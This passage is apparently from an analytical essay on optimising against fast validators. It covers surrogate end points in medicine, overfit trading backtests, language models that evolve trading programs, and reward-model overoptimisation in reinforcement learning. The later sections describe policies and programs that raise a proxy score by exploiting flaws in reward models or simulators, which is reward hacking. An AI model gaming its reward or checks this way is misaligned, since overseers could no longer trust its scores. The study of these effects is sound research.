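A slow loop can also reach an exploit, but people have more chances to notice a problem along the way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell formalize this with a model in which a person reviews the machine at regular intervals and either changes its proxy or switches it off.

They first consider a machine that might destroy any amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. Switching it off at once, which is the same as keeping the present version, then gives the best guarantee. They next assume a more efficient machine that takes from omitted attributes only to improve those in the proxy. If the person builds the proxy from the attributes that currently yield the most utility for the resources they use, any rise in the proxy raises utility as long as the machine stays close enough to the current state.

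If the machine moves at a speed below ε and the reviews are δ apart, it travels less than ε × δ between them. The guarantee holds if every state within that distance is inside the safe neighbourhood. A machine that moves ten times as fast therefore needs reviews ten times as often. This is difficult in practice because someone has to know how large the neighbourhood is and which attributes matter most.

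In the exploit example, a slow check on every winner would stop the loop from adopting an exploit, but it wouldn't make the validator useful. A thousand candidates contain ten exploits on average, all at the top of the ranking. A trader who worked down the ranking, testing each candidate with a year of live trading, would typically spend about ten years rejecting exploits before reaching an ordinary strategy.

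### A good score by the wrong route

So far the validator has mostly been used to choose among existing candidates. An optimiser that edits a candidate to raise its score is intervening, and a correlation among existing candidates doesn't establish what an intervention will do.

Medical researchers have long faced this problem with surrogate end points, which act as validators for treatments. *Resolving paradoxes involving surrogate end points* (Baker, Izmirlian and Kipnis, 2005) defines a surrogate end point as a measure that researchers can obtain sooner, more cheaply or less invasively than the health outcome they care about. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) describes a surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and the surrogate has a good effect on the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

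The standard example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Heart-attack survivors whose hearts produce frequent extra beats face a higher risk of sudden death, so drugs that suppress the beats looked likely to save lives. The trial recruited patients with at least six extra beats an hour and first tested whether one of three drugs suppressed the beats. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), a drug did so in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, and only those patients were then randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo.

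After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on matching placebos (3.0%). That is roughly one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebos, a similar difference.

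CAST is unusually direct evidence that a signal can be worse than none. Every patient in the comparison had already passed the fast test, so failure to suppress the beats doesn't explain why the drugs failed. The placebo group shows what happened to similar patients who went without these drugs. But the trial tested one surrogate and a few drugs in a particular group of patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticises doctors for extending its result to other kinds of heart disease without direct evidence.

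*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions, from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, for judging whether a surrogate might mislead:

- Could the treatment harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate? *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* gives the example of a long-term risk of lethal toxicity.
- Could something else cause both the good surrogate and the good outcome? Raising the surrogate might then achieve nothing.
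- Could the treatment improve the surrogate in different people from those in whom the surrogate affects the outcome?

The last of these can arise in a loop without bad intent. Suppose a coding tool's validator has 60 artificial problems that don't matter to users and 40 that resemble their work. An edit lets the tool solve 30 more of the artificial problems but 10 fewer of the realistic ones. The score rises by 20 and users are worse off, even though solving more of the 100 problems is good for users on average.

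Evidence of causation is therefore not enough if it concerns only averages. In *Criteria for surrogate end points based on causal distributions*, Ju and Geng (2010) show that the paradox can occur even when the treatment's average effect on the surrogate and the surrogate's average effect on the outcome are both positive. They trace this to unobserved confounders, which influence both the surrogate and the outcome. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* adds that the usual statistical tests of a surrogate can't fully rule out the paradox.

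Some surrogates do work, and *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) gives blood pressure as an example. Patients notice no immediate benefit from lowering it, but trials had shown that treatment to lower it also reduced heart attacks and strokes. The equivalent evidence for a loop would be that past edits that raised the score also improved the target.

### When a good score replaces other checks

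As Ellenberg describes, blood pressure was trusted enough that trials of new drugs for it had to show only that the drugs lowered it, and didn't have to count heart attacks. This saves years and is reasonable while new drugs resemble the old ones, but trials may miss the harm a new drug does in some other way.

The damage can be hard to see even when people look for it. At the death rates in CAST, a trial with 50 patients in each group would have, on average, about four deaths on the drugs and one or two on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet the same trial might be large enough to show that a drug suppresses extra beats. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a reporting checklist, now recommends that researchers state whether a trial that relies on a surrogate is large and long enough to capture potential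 harms.

People may also have reasons to prefer the fast score. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts the philosopher Bennett Holman's argument that the history of these heart drugs is a case of massive sponsorship bias, driven by the pharmaceutical industry's financial interests. On that account, the surrogate's failure had as much to do with who benefited from it as with its statistics.

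This is the hardest of the five premises to defend as a general rule. People can still run a slow check after seeing a good score, and researchers ran CAST because they decided that suppressing extra heartbeats wasn't enough proof.

### Good's theorem

Decision theorists argue that a signal cannot be worse than none, because anyone who has it can ignore it. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that if information is free, someone who maximises expected utility and updates beliefs by Bayes' rule never expects to do worse by looking at it before choosing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

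The proof takes one line. Let a be an act, e a possible result of the observation, P(e) its probability and EU an expected utility. Then

Σ P(e) × max EU(a | e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × EU(a | e) = max EU(a)

Each maximum is over the available acts. The left side is the value of looking first and then choosing the best act given the result. The right side is the value of choosing the best act now. Looking first can't be worse, because the chooser could still pick the act that is best now, whatever the result. The optimizer's curse depends on the same inequality.

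Noise in the validator does not refute this. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the theorem to people who update on uncertain information. Good is also right in the exploit example. A Bayesian who knew how the example worked would recognise a score of exactly 5 as an exploit, discard it and take the best of the rest. With a thousand candidates, that yields about +1.6, while a loop that takes the highest score gets −3.0 from the same scores. The scores contain useful information, so the harm comes from the loop's rule for using them.

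Changing the rule is harder when nobody knows about the exploits. Good's theorem guarantees a gain in expected utility as calculated from the chooser's own beliefs, which may be wrong. Someone who assigned exploits zero probability would take the highest score, expect +1.6 and get −3.0. This is consistent with the theorem, but it makes the guarantee much less reassuring for anyone who has to rely on a new validator.

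The theorem also assumes that the options are fixed and that looking at the evidence doesn't change how well they will turn out. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the general conclusion "clearly false" and examines the presuppositions behind the proof. Scoring a fixed list of candidates can satisfy these presuppositions, but a training algorithm that uses each score to decide what to produce next violates them, because the score changes which options exist. Over many rounds, the pool can fill with candidates that score well because of the validator's errors.

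Finally, Good's theorem assumes that information is free. A fast score may take almost no compute, but it isn't free if a team skips the slow check because of a good score and misses the problems that check would have caught.

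## Overfit backtests in trading

Trading is a good place to study fast validators because, as new prices arrive, researchers can compare a strategy's backtest with what the strategy went on to earn.

### How a backtest runs and goes wrong

A backtest replays past prices one step at a time. At each step, the strategy receives the data up to that moment and outputs a target position. The simulator works out whether the order would have gone through and at what price, subtracts fees, and updates the cash and holdings. It then summarizes the gains and losses as one number, usually the Sharpe ratio. This is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns, stated per year. A strategy that beats the risk-free rate by an average of 8 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.8.

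Bernardini and de Castro (2021), in *Is it a great Autonomous Trading Strategy or you are just fooling yourself*, list several common mistakes:

- Look-ahead: the strategy uses information that nobody had at the time. A company may publish its December accounts in February, but a database can file them under 31 December, with later corrections included.
- Survivorship: the simulation covers only companies that are still listed, and leaves out those that went bankrupt.
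- Ignored costs: these include the cost of borrowing shares in order to sell them short, which is often unknown.
- Market impact: a large order moves the price against the trader, but the simulator fills it at the old price.

These mistakes inflate the results of some strategies more than others. Survivorship bias, for instance, has the largest effect on strategies that buy shares after a steep fall, because the companies that never recovered are missing from the data, and a longer price history doesn't correct this.

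The choice of simulation software can also change a backtest's result. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (Yin, Miki and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 15 strategies through five simulation engines, using 180 large US stocks from 2020 to 2024. For the one strategy with no trading costs, all five engines gave identical results. With costs, the largest gap in total return between two engines stayed below 0.75% for most strategies but reached 3.71% for one that reshuffled its whole portfolio every month. The paper equates this gap with $37 million a year on a $1 billion portfolio, but it built up over five years, so the yearly figure should be smaller. The choice of engine never changed the sign of a strategy's Sharpe ratio.

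Those comparisons were run after problems with the backtesting engines had been fixed. One engine, Backtrader, divides the user's commission rate by 100 unless the user changes a setting, so a trader who enters 0.18% pays 0.0018% in the simulation. The resulting profit curve still looks plausible. Another engine processed only 62 of the 1,258 trading days and then stopped without an error message.

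Survivorship bias is easy to introduce, and keeping only stocks with complete price histories is a standard way of doing so. Yin and colleagues write that having complete histories for all 180 stocks removes concerns about it. The bias doesn't harm a comparison of engines, but it would harm a search for a strategy.

### The best of many skill-less strategies

Even in a simulator with none of these faults, a strategy can do well by luck. Suppose a strategy has no skill, so its true Sharpe ratio is zero, and a trader estimates the ratio from y years of data with q returns a year. The estimated ratio for a single period has a standard error of 1/√(yq). Converting the estimate to a yearly figure multiplies that error by √q, which leaves 1/√y. A year of minute-by-minute prices therefore gives no better estimate than a year of weekly prices.

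If a trader backtests N independent strategies of this kind and keeps the best, its expected Sharpe ratio is e(N)/√y, where e(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, turn this round to find the minimum backtest length. To keep the expected best score of skill-less strategies down to S, the backtest needs about

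(e(N) / S)² years, which is less than 2 ln N / S²

The second expression is a simple upper bound on the first. For S = 1, the figures are:

| Strategies tried (N) | Expected best Sharpe ratio, five years of data | Minimum backtest length (years) | Simple upper bound (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| 45 | 0.99 | 4.9 | 7.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 10.5 | 13.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.17 | 23.6 | 27.6 |

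Bailey and colleagues advise against trying more than 45 independent strategies on five years of data, because beyond that a Sharpe ratio of 1 from a strategy without skill is "almost guaranteed". That is an overstatement at 45 strategies, where the expected highest Sharpe ratio is about 1 and the chance that the highest exceeds 1 is 44%. With a thousand strategies, it is practically certain. They also describe the minimum backtest length as necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy result.

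The calculation assumes independent strategies, while most searches try many versions of one idea. The paper gives an example of a search for the best days of the month to hold an asset. It generated about four years of daily prices as a random walk, which has no pattern to find, and tested 8,800 combinations of entry day, holding period, stop-loss and direction. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a standard test that ignored the search put the probability of a true ratio below zero at less than 1%. But 8,800 independent strategies would have produced a best score of about 1.9. A score of 1.27 is what roughly a hundred independent strategies would produce on average, so the overlap between the combinations probably made the search much smaller than it looked. (This was a single simulated history, so the estimate is rough.)

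Real searches presumably include some strategies with true Sharpe ratios above zero. Suppose the true ratios average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.2. With five years of data, luck adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.45 to each backtested ratio. The strategy with the best backtest out of a thousand then has a backtested ratio of about 1.59 and an expected true ratio of 0.26. That is better than a random pick, which would average zero, but a trader who borrowed heavily because of the 1.59 could lose a great deal of money.

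A year of live trading is also a much noisier slow check than the one assumed in the earlier examples. The standard error of a Sharpe ratio measured over one year is about 1, so a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 earns less than the risk-free rate in about one year in six.

This arithmetic requires knowing N, the number of trials. Bailey and colleagues compare hiding that number to an old fraud. A forecaster writes to 102,400 investors, tells half of them that the market will rise next month and the other half that it will fall, then drops everyone who got the wrong forecast and repeats the process with the rest. After ten months, 100 investors have seen ten correct forecasts in a row. Unlike the forecaster, an analyst who discards 999 backtests and shows a client the last one may sincerely believe in it.

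### When the winner of the past does worse than average

A trader who selects a strategy only for its luck ends up with an average one. Bailey and colleagues showed this by simulating strategies as random walks and each time choosing the one that performed best in the first half. The chosen strategies' Sharpe ratios centred on 1.7 in the first half and on zero in the second.

Changing one assumption makes the result much worse. If every strategy must finish the whole period with the same total gain, the more a strategy gains in the first half, the less it gains in the second. Choosing the strategy with the best first half then means choosing the one with the worst second half, provided the strategies are equally volatile. The effect is the same under a milder assumption, in which a strategy's accumulated profit drifts back towards a long-run level and half of any lead disappears in about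 138 observations.

The paper calls these compensation effects and suggests several causes, including crowded trades, market corrections and bursting bubbles. It concludes that a good backtest, without any control for overfitting, is "an indicator of negative future results". The mathematics supports this conclusion only where gains reverse, and the simulations assume that they do. Data on later results would be needed to tell whether real strategies behave this way.

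### The probability of backtest overfitting

A trader who has kept the returns of every strategy tried can look for reversals within the history itself. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, define that probability as the chance that the strategy with the best score on one part of the data ranks below the median on the rest. Their method of estimating it, combinatorially symmetric cross-validation, works as follows:

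1. Put the returns of all N strategies in a table, with one column per strategy and one row per period.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of consecutive blocks. The documentation of fynance's *pbo*, a software implementation, gives 16 as the default.
3. Choose half the blocks as the selection set and use the other half as the test set. With 16 blocks there are 12,870 ways to do this.
4. For each way, find the strategy with the best Sharpe ratio on the selection set.
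5. Find that strategy's rank among all N on the test set.
6. Report the share of splits in which it ranks below the median.

In a small example, four strategies have these returns over four years, in percent:

| Strategy | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

There are six ways to choose two years for selection. For simplicity, the highest total return wins. In the three splits where the selection set includes year 1, A wins because of its 9% return that year, then comes last on the other two years. In the other three splits, B wins and comes second on the test set. The winner ranks below the median in three of the six splits, so the estimate is 50%.

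B has the highest total over the full history, and nothing in the table suggests that it is a bad strategy. The 50% is the failure rate of the selection method, which picks the highest total from two years of data. For independent strategies with no skill, the estimate also averages 50%, because the past winner is equally likely to land anywhere in the test ranking. Figures well above that would be a sign of compensation effects.

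The method uses all the data for both selection and testing, and needs no information about how the strategies work. But it depends on the table of returns it starts with. Look-ahead bias, survivorship bias and missing costs inflate the returns in every block, so a strategy that exploits them does well in both selection and testing. The method also can't account for trials that the analyst deleted or market changes after the data ends. A low estimate means only that the selected strategy usually ranks above the median in testing, which can happen even if every strategy loses money.

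An analyst can even lower the estimated probability of overfitting by adding bad strategies. If 50 strategies that lose heavily in every period are added to 50 with no skill, the chosen strategy will come from the original 50 and will always beat the added ones on the test set. The estimate then drops from about 50% to zero, although the chosen strategy is no better than before.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

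Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, instead test whether the winner's score is higher than luck would explain. According to Yin and colleagues, the method adjusts the threshold for the number of trials and for the skewness and kurtosis of the returns. Negative skewness means large losses are more common than equally large gains, and kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are (3 for a normal distribution).

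The first step is to estimate how many independent strategies the search tried, N, and the standard deviation of their Sharpe ratios, d. The best of N strategies with no skill would then score about

S₀ = d × e(N)

The second step measures how far the winner's score S lies above S₀, in standard errors:

z = (S − S₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × S + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × S²)

Here T is the number of returns, and S and S₀ are per period, not per year. The deflated Sharpe ratio is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

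Suppose a strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 1.6 over five years of daily, normally distributed returns, and the Sharpe ratios of all the strategies searched have a standard deviation of 0.45, as expected from luck. Tested as if it were the only strategy tried, its ratio is 3.6 standard errors above zero, which corresponds to a probability of 99.98%. For the same backtest, the deflated probability is about 98% if the stated number of trials is ten, 63% if it is a thousand, and 10% if it is a million.

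The shape of the returns can matter as much. A fund that sells insurance against market crashes earns small, steady amounts until a crash comes. If the same yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.6 came from 60 monthly returns with a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 10, it would be 2.3 standard errors above zero, compared with 3.4 for normally distributed returns. But the correction uses the sample's skewness and kurtosis, so it misses the crash risk of a fund that has not yet been through a crash.

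The deflated ratio misses some of the same errors as cross-validation. If a simulator leaves out costs, S rises, and the formula treats the extra return as skill. The ratio also depends heavily on an accurate N. When trials overlap, the analyst has to estimate how many independent trials they amount to. Bailey and colleagues suggest using principal component analysis, which reduces many correlated series to a few uncorrelated ones. The usual safeguard, reserving some data for a final test, doesn't account for the number of trials. MathInvestor's *FAQs on backtest overfitting* explains that an analyst who applies a test at the 95% confidence level 20 times should expect it to miss an overfit strategy about once.

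### Backtests against later results

Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All That Glitters Is Not Gold*, studied 888 algorithms that users had developed on Quantopian, a platform for writing and backtesting trading strategies. Each had at least six months of later data that its developer hadn't seen when writing it. The backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance, which corresponds to a correlation of at most 0.16 in size. The more backtests a developer had run on a strategy, the larger its shortfall was, as the theory of selection on luck would predict. (Developers with weaker ideas may also run more backtests.)

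That correlation understates how informative the backtests were, because six months of returns is a very noisy measure of skill. Over half a year, the standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio is about 1.4. If true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, knowing them exactly would explain only 11% of the variation in six-month results. Volatility and the largest past loss in the backtests predicted later performance better than the Sharpe ratio did, and a machine-learning model that combined many backtest features explained 17% of the variation on algorithms it hadn't seen. As Yin and colleagues note, both periods used the same simulation engine, so the gap reflects overfitting and changes in the market rather than differences between engines.

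*Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez, 2017) examined 215 strategies that investment banks had developed and marketed. Sharpe ratios fell by a median of 73% between the backtest and the live period. The fall was over 30 percentage points larger for the most complex strategies than for the simplest, which is consistent with overfitting because complex strategies have more settings to tune. But banks launch a strategy only if its backtest looks good, so some decline was inevitable. The study also can't fully separate the effect of luck in the backtest from the effects of less favourable markets or rivals copying the trades.

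McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, found a way to separate two of these causes. They took 97 characteristics of companies that academic papers had found to predict share returns, and divided the history of each into three periods:

- the years that the original paper had studied
- the years between the end of that sample and the paper's publication
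- the years after publication

Returns were 26% lower in the period after the original sample ended and before the paper was published. Most traders couldn't have read the paper by then, so the likely cause was luck in the original sample. After publication, returns were 58% below their original level, and McLean and Pontiff attribute the extra 32 percentage points to investors who traded on what they had read. The 26% is an upper estimate for overfitting, because some investors may have seen early drafts or found the effect for themselves.

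If the published predictors had all been luck, their returns would have fallen by about 100% in the middle period. Instead, they kept roughly three-quarters of their return in that period and 42% after publication. Their average return shrank but stayed positive, so the compensation effects in Bailey and colleagues' simulations don't seem to apply to this group of strategies.

Researchers still dispute how many published effects are real. Bailey and colleagues cite Harvey, Liu and Zhu, who argue that hundreds of papers claim to have found hundreds of factors that predict share returns, and that most of these findings are likely false. According to Yin and colleagues, Harvey and colleagues recommended in 2016 that a new factor's estimated effect be at least 3 standard errors from zero, instead of the customary 2. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen disagree in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*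 (2023). They assembled 153 factors and data from 93 countries, and report a replication rate of about 82% for the United States.

Recalculating an effect from the same years of US data can't rule out luck, because any chance pattern in the data will appear again. Data from other countries is better evidence, since most of the original studies used only American shares. The statistical model also pools information across factors, which shrinks each estimate towards those of similar factors. Across these studies, many of the predictors that passed academic filtering seem to be real, whereas the backtests on Quantopian and at the banks badly overstated performance. One plausible reason is that an academic usually needs an economic argument and a simple rule, which limits the search. But a real effect can still be a poor investment after trading costs, which studies of factors often leave out.

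### Language models that write strategies

An automated optimiser can run more backtests than most analysts would. *MadEvolve* (Kvasiuk, Li and colleagues, 2026) used several language models to rewrite parts of a Bitcoin trading program. In each round, a model received an existing version with its score, plus some other successful versions, and proposed a change. A simulator then replayed every minute of 2024 and scored the new version by its profit after fees and estimated market impact. The search used only the 2024 results, and the period from January to 10 October 2025 was held out.

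The runs scored between 743 and 1,059 programs each. They differed in which parts of the program the models could change:

| Parts open to change | Sharpe ratio, 2024 | Sharpe ratio, 2025 | Profit, 2024 | Profit, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting program) | 4.81 | 3.82 | $83,000 | $47,000 |
| Target position | 4.83 | 4.45 | $533,000 | $271,000 |
| Order placement | 6.49 | 5.12 | $2,238,000 | $1,205,000 |
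| Both | 6.51 | 5.11 | $973,000 | $473,000 |
| Both, and the forecasting inputs | 8.85 | 5.65 | $1,855,000 | $724,000 |

Every run improved on the starting program in the 2025 hold-out period. Profits were lower than in 2024 for every run and for the starting program, partly because the period was shorter. Comparing each run with the starting program accounts for this. The order-placement run made 27 times the starting program's profit in 2024 and 26 times in 2025, so almost all of its gain carried over. The run with the most freedom made 22 times the starting program's profit in 2024 and 15 times in 2025, and it kept less than half of its improvement in Sharpe ratio.

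Much of the extra profit came from larger trades. To allow for this, Kvasiuk and colleagues estimated what the starting program would have earned at the same volume. In 2025, the new programs earned 1.2 to 2.9 times that estimate.

For the run with the most freedom, the paper also plots how the leading program at each stage would have done in 2025. That result rose from $47,000 to $724,000 as the 2024 score climbed. If the search had mostly selected for luck, it should have stayed flat or fallen. The rise was not smooth, though. Around the 109th program, the leader on 2024 data would have lost money in 2025, and it kept the lead until the 135th. Anyone who stopped the search in between would have done better in 2025 with the starting program.

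The paper argues that luck can't explain the final result, but its calculation overstates how certain the improvement is. It treats each candidate's 2024 profit as a random draw around the starting program's, with a standard deviation of $17,200, and places the winner 103 standard deviations above. The $17,200 comes from the starting program's small trades. The winner traded about 15 times as much, and the same formula (profit divided by Sharpe ratio) gives it a standard deviation of about $210,000. The Sharpe ratio is a fairer measure because it doesn't rise with trade size. In 2025 the winner's ratio was 5.65, which was 1.83 higher than the starting program's. The standard error of a single ratio over that period is about 1.1, so the winner's ratio is clearly above zero, but the size of the improvement is much less certain. The error in the difference may be smaller than the error in a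 single ratio, since both programs traded the same market on the same days.

Forecast accuracy was a poor validator for profit. In a separate run, the models changed only the inputs to the price forecast and were scored on how well it predicted returns. By one measure, the forecast became about twice as good, both in 2024 and on new data from 2025. In the original trading program, the new forecast raised the 2024 profit from $83,000 to $207,000 but cut the 2025 profit from $47,000 to $28,000, probably because the program's settings suited the old forecast's scale. After the researchers retuned eight settings for each forecast on 2024 data, the program earned $160,000 in 2025 with the new forecast and $103,000 with the old one.

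All these comparisons rely on one simulator. Kvasiuk and colleagues caution that both periods use the same backtest logic and that their results don't transfer directly to live trading. The price data combine several exchanges, so no one could have traded at exactly those prices. The simulator fills a buy order completely whenever the minute's lowest price is below the order's limit, even if only a few coins changed hands at that price. Kvasiuk and colleagues attribute the high forecast accuracy to artificial patterns in the combined data. Because those patterns are present in both years, a program that exploits them will pass the hold-out.

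The largest profit came from the run that could change how the program places orders, probably partly because the simulator's assumptions are most generous there. The run may have found genuine improvements too, but testing on the hold-out doesn't separate them from exploits. The starting program forecasts prices from just three moving averages, so its Sharpe ratio of 4.81 also suggests that the simulator makes trading too easy.

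The hold-out may not have been fully independent either. The paper capped the number of adjustable settings after early trials did well on the validation period but failed out of sample. If that failure showed up in the 2025 data, the hold-out had already influenced the design of the later runs.

### Models that already know what happened

It is harder to withhold test data from an optimiser that has read about the test period. Bailey and colleagues raised this problem for human researchers. Experienced researchers know how markets moved in the years set aside for testing and may use that knowledge without meaning to. A language model can have the same problem because its training text can include price histories, company results and years of commentary on both.

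Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found in *The Memorization Problem* that models could recall exact values of major economic indicators from before their knowledge cutoff, the date their training data ends. Telling a model to ignore anything it learned after a given date didn't prevent this. Hiding company names offered little protection, because models could often identify the company from small clues. A correct forecast for a date before the cutoff may therefore be recalled rather than predicted, and the answer alone isn't enough to tell which.

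*Profit Mirage* (2025) reports that trading agents, in which a language model makes the investment decisions, lost their impressive backtested returns once the test moved past the model's knowledge cutoff. A backtest can mislead even without leakage from the model's memory of prices, because choosing a favourable period and a handful of well-known shares is another form of selection. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) extended the evaluation to two decades and more than 100 stocks and funds, and found that advantages reported on short periods and few shares largely faded.

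MadEvolve is less exposed than a trading agent, because its models write fixed rules and are not given the date on which a rule will act. The models are unlikely to have memorised Bitcoin's price minute by minute, but they could still favour rules that suit a period covered in their training data. One of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, was released in February 2026, months after the hold-out period ended.

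Bernardini and de Castro recommend a final stage in which the strategy runs on live prices without real money, since nobody can have trained on data that doesn't exist yet. This removes leakage but is slow. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about four years before its expected result is two standard errors above zero. A developer who replaces the language model every few months won't collect that much clean data on any one version.

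## Learned reward models and test suites in reinforcement learning

Unlike trading profit, which a backtest can calculate, helpfulness has no formula, so AI developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. They then reward the policy for answers that score well. The reward model serves as the validator, and because it is also a trained model, it has blind spots that nobody intended.

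### Learning a score from comparisons

Annotators look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into a prediction:

P(annotator prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

If two responses have equal scores, the predicted split between annotators' choices is even. Annotators are predicted to choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time when it leads by one point, and 88% when it leads by two. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so a bias that shifts every score equally has no effect.

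Developers can optimise against the finished reward model by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. As reinforcement learning changes the policy, the reward model scores text that is less and less like the text the annotators compared. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this shift as a central concern.

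### The gold-model experiment

Measuring the damage with human annotators would take a very large number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers used 90,000 of the pairs to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

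The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. Two curves fitted the gold score well:

- best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

R is the average gold score, scaled so that the starting model scores zero and one unit is the spread of gold scores. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting one. α sets the gain per unit of distance early on, and β sets how quickly that gain falls. Both α and β depend on the method and the proxy.

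For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao et al. chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it at 60,000, where it held. With α = 1 and β = 0.25 (illustrative values, not theirs), the gold score is 0.83 at n = 10, peaks at 1.00 near n = 147 and drops to 0.66 at n = 60,000. On this curve, even a badly over-optimised choice beats a random one on average until n reaches about 24 million, where the gold score returns to zero.

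Reinforcement learning can travel much further from the starting model, because each update builds on the last. Its curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Beyond that point, the formula predicts a model worse than the one that entered training. (The formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.)

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence and acted much like stopping early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training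 settings.

Independent, normally distributed error can't explain the fall. Heavy-tailed error could in theory, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the fall mostly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

The experiment measures how far a small model diverges from a large "gold" model. The gold model is itself an imperfect stand-in for people, and optimising against real human labels would also introduce any gap between those labels and what people want.

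### What later experiments confirmed and revised

Direct alignment methods, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, show the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length, the best-known flaw in such training, didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

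The original experiment found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They assume that the gold scores of possible answers are normally distributed and prove that no policy can gain more than

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of gold scores, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit. More data raises it slowly. Doubling M from 300,000 to 600,000 raises it by about 3% if p is 1 and about 5% if p is 0.001.

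To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For the smallest proxies, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, against 80.3% for √M. Log M explained 99.0%, which is too close to separate it from √(log M), although the results for larger proxies favour √(log M). The bound concerns the most that a policy could gain, so it doesn't explain why the gold score falls after its peak. They haven't tested the bound with human preferences or with a policy that undergoes training.

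Many newer reward models are language models that write out a verdict. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used such judges to train models that write stories. Some judges reasoned before choosing between two stories, and others gave only an answer. On a fixed set of story pairs, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached the higher peak rating.

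One reasoning judge agreed with the gold model on 83.2% of the fixed pairs. The policy trained with it reached a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the earlier version would win about 85% of the gold model's comparisons. An untrained version of the same judge, with 60.0% accuracy, produced a policy rated 542 at the same step.

This is strong evidence that accuracy on a fixed sample isn't enough to decide which judge to train against. It is weaker evidence that reasoning makes a judge worse, because the two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained. The gold model was an answer-only judge, which may have biased the comparison, and Raychev and colleagues call a small follow-up with a different gold judge inconclusive.

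Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons should raise the final gold score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* calculates that k rounds add β × d × log k to that score, so each doubling of k adds the same amount. The calculation assumes that α and β stay constant from round to round, which the experiment didn't check. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that overoptimisation has remained consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

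### Empty answers that judges accept

A language model can also judge responses to questions that have a correct answer. It receives the question, the policy's response and a reference answer, and outputs yes or no. This should be easy, since the judge only has to compare two answers.

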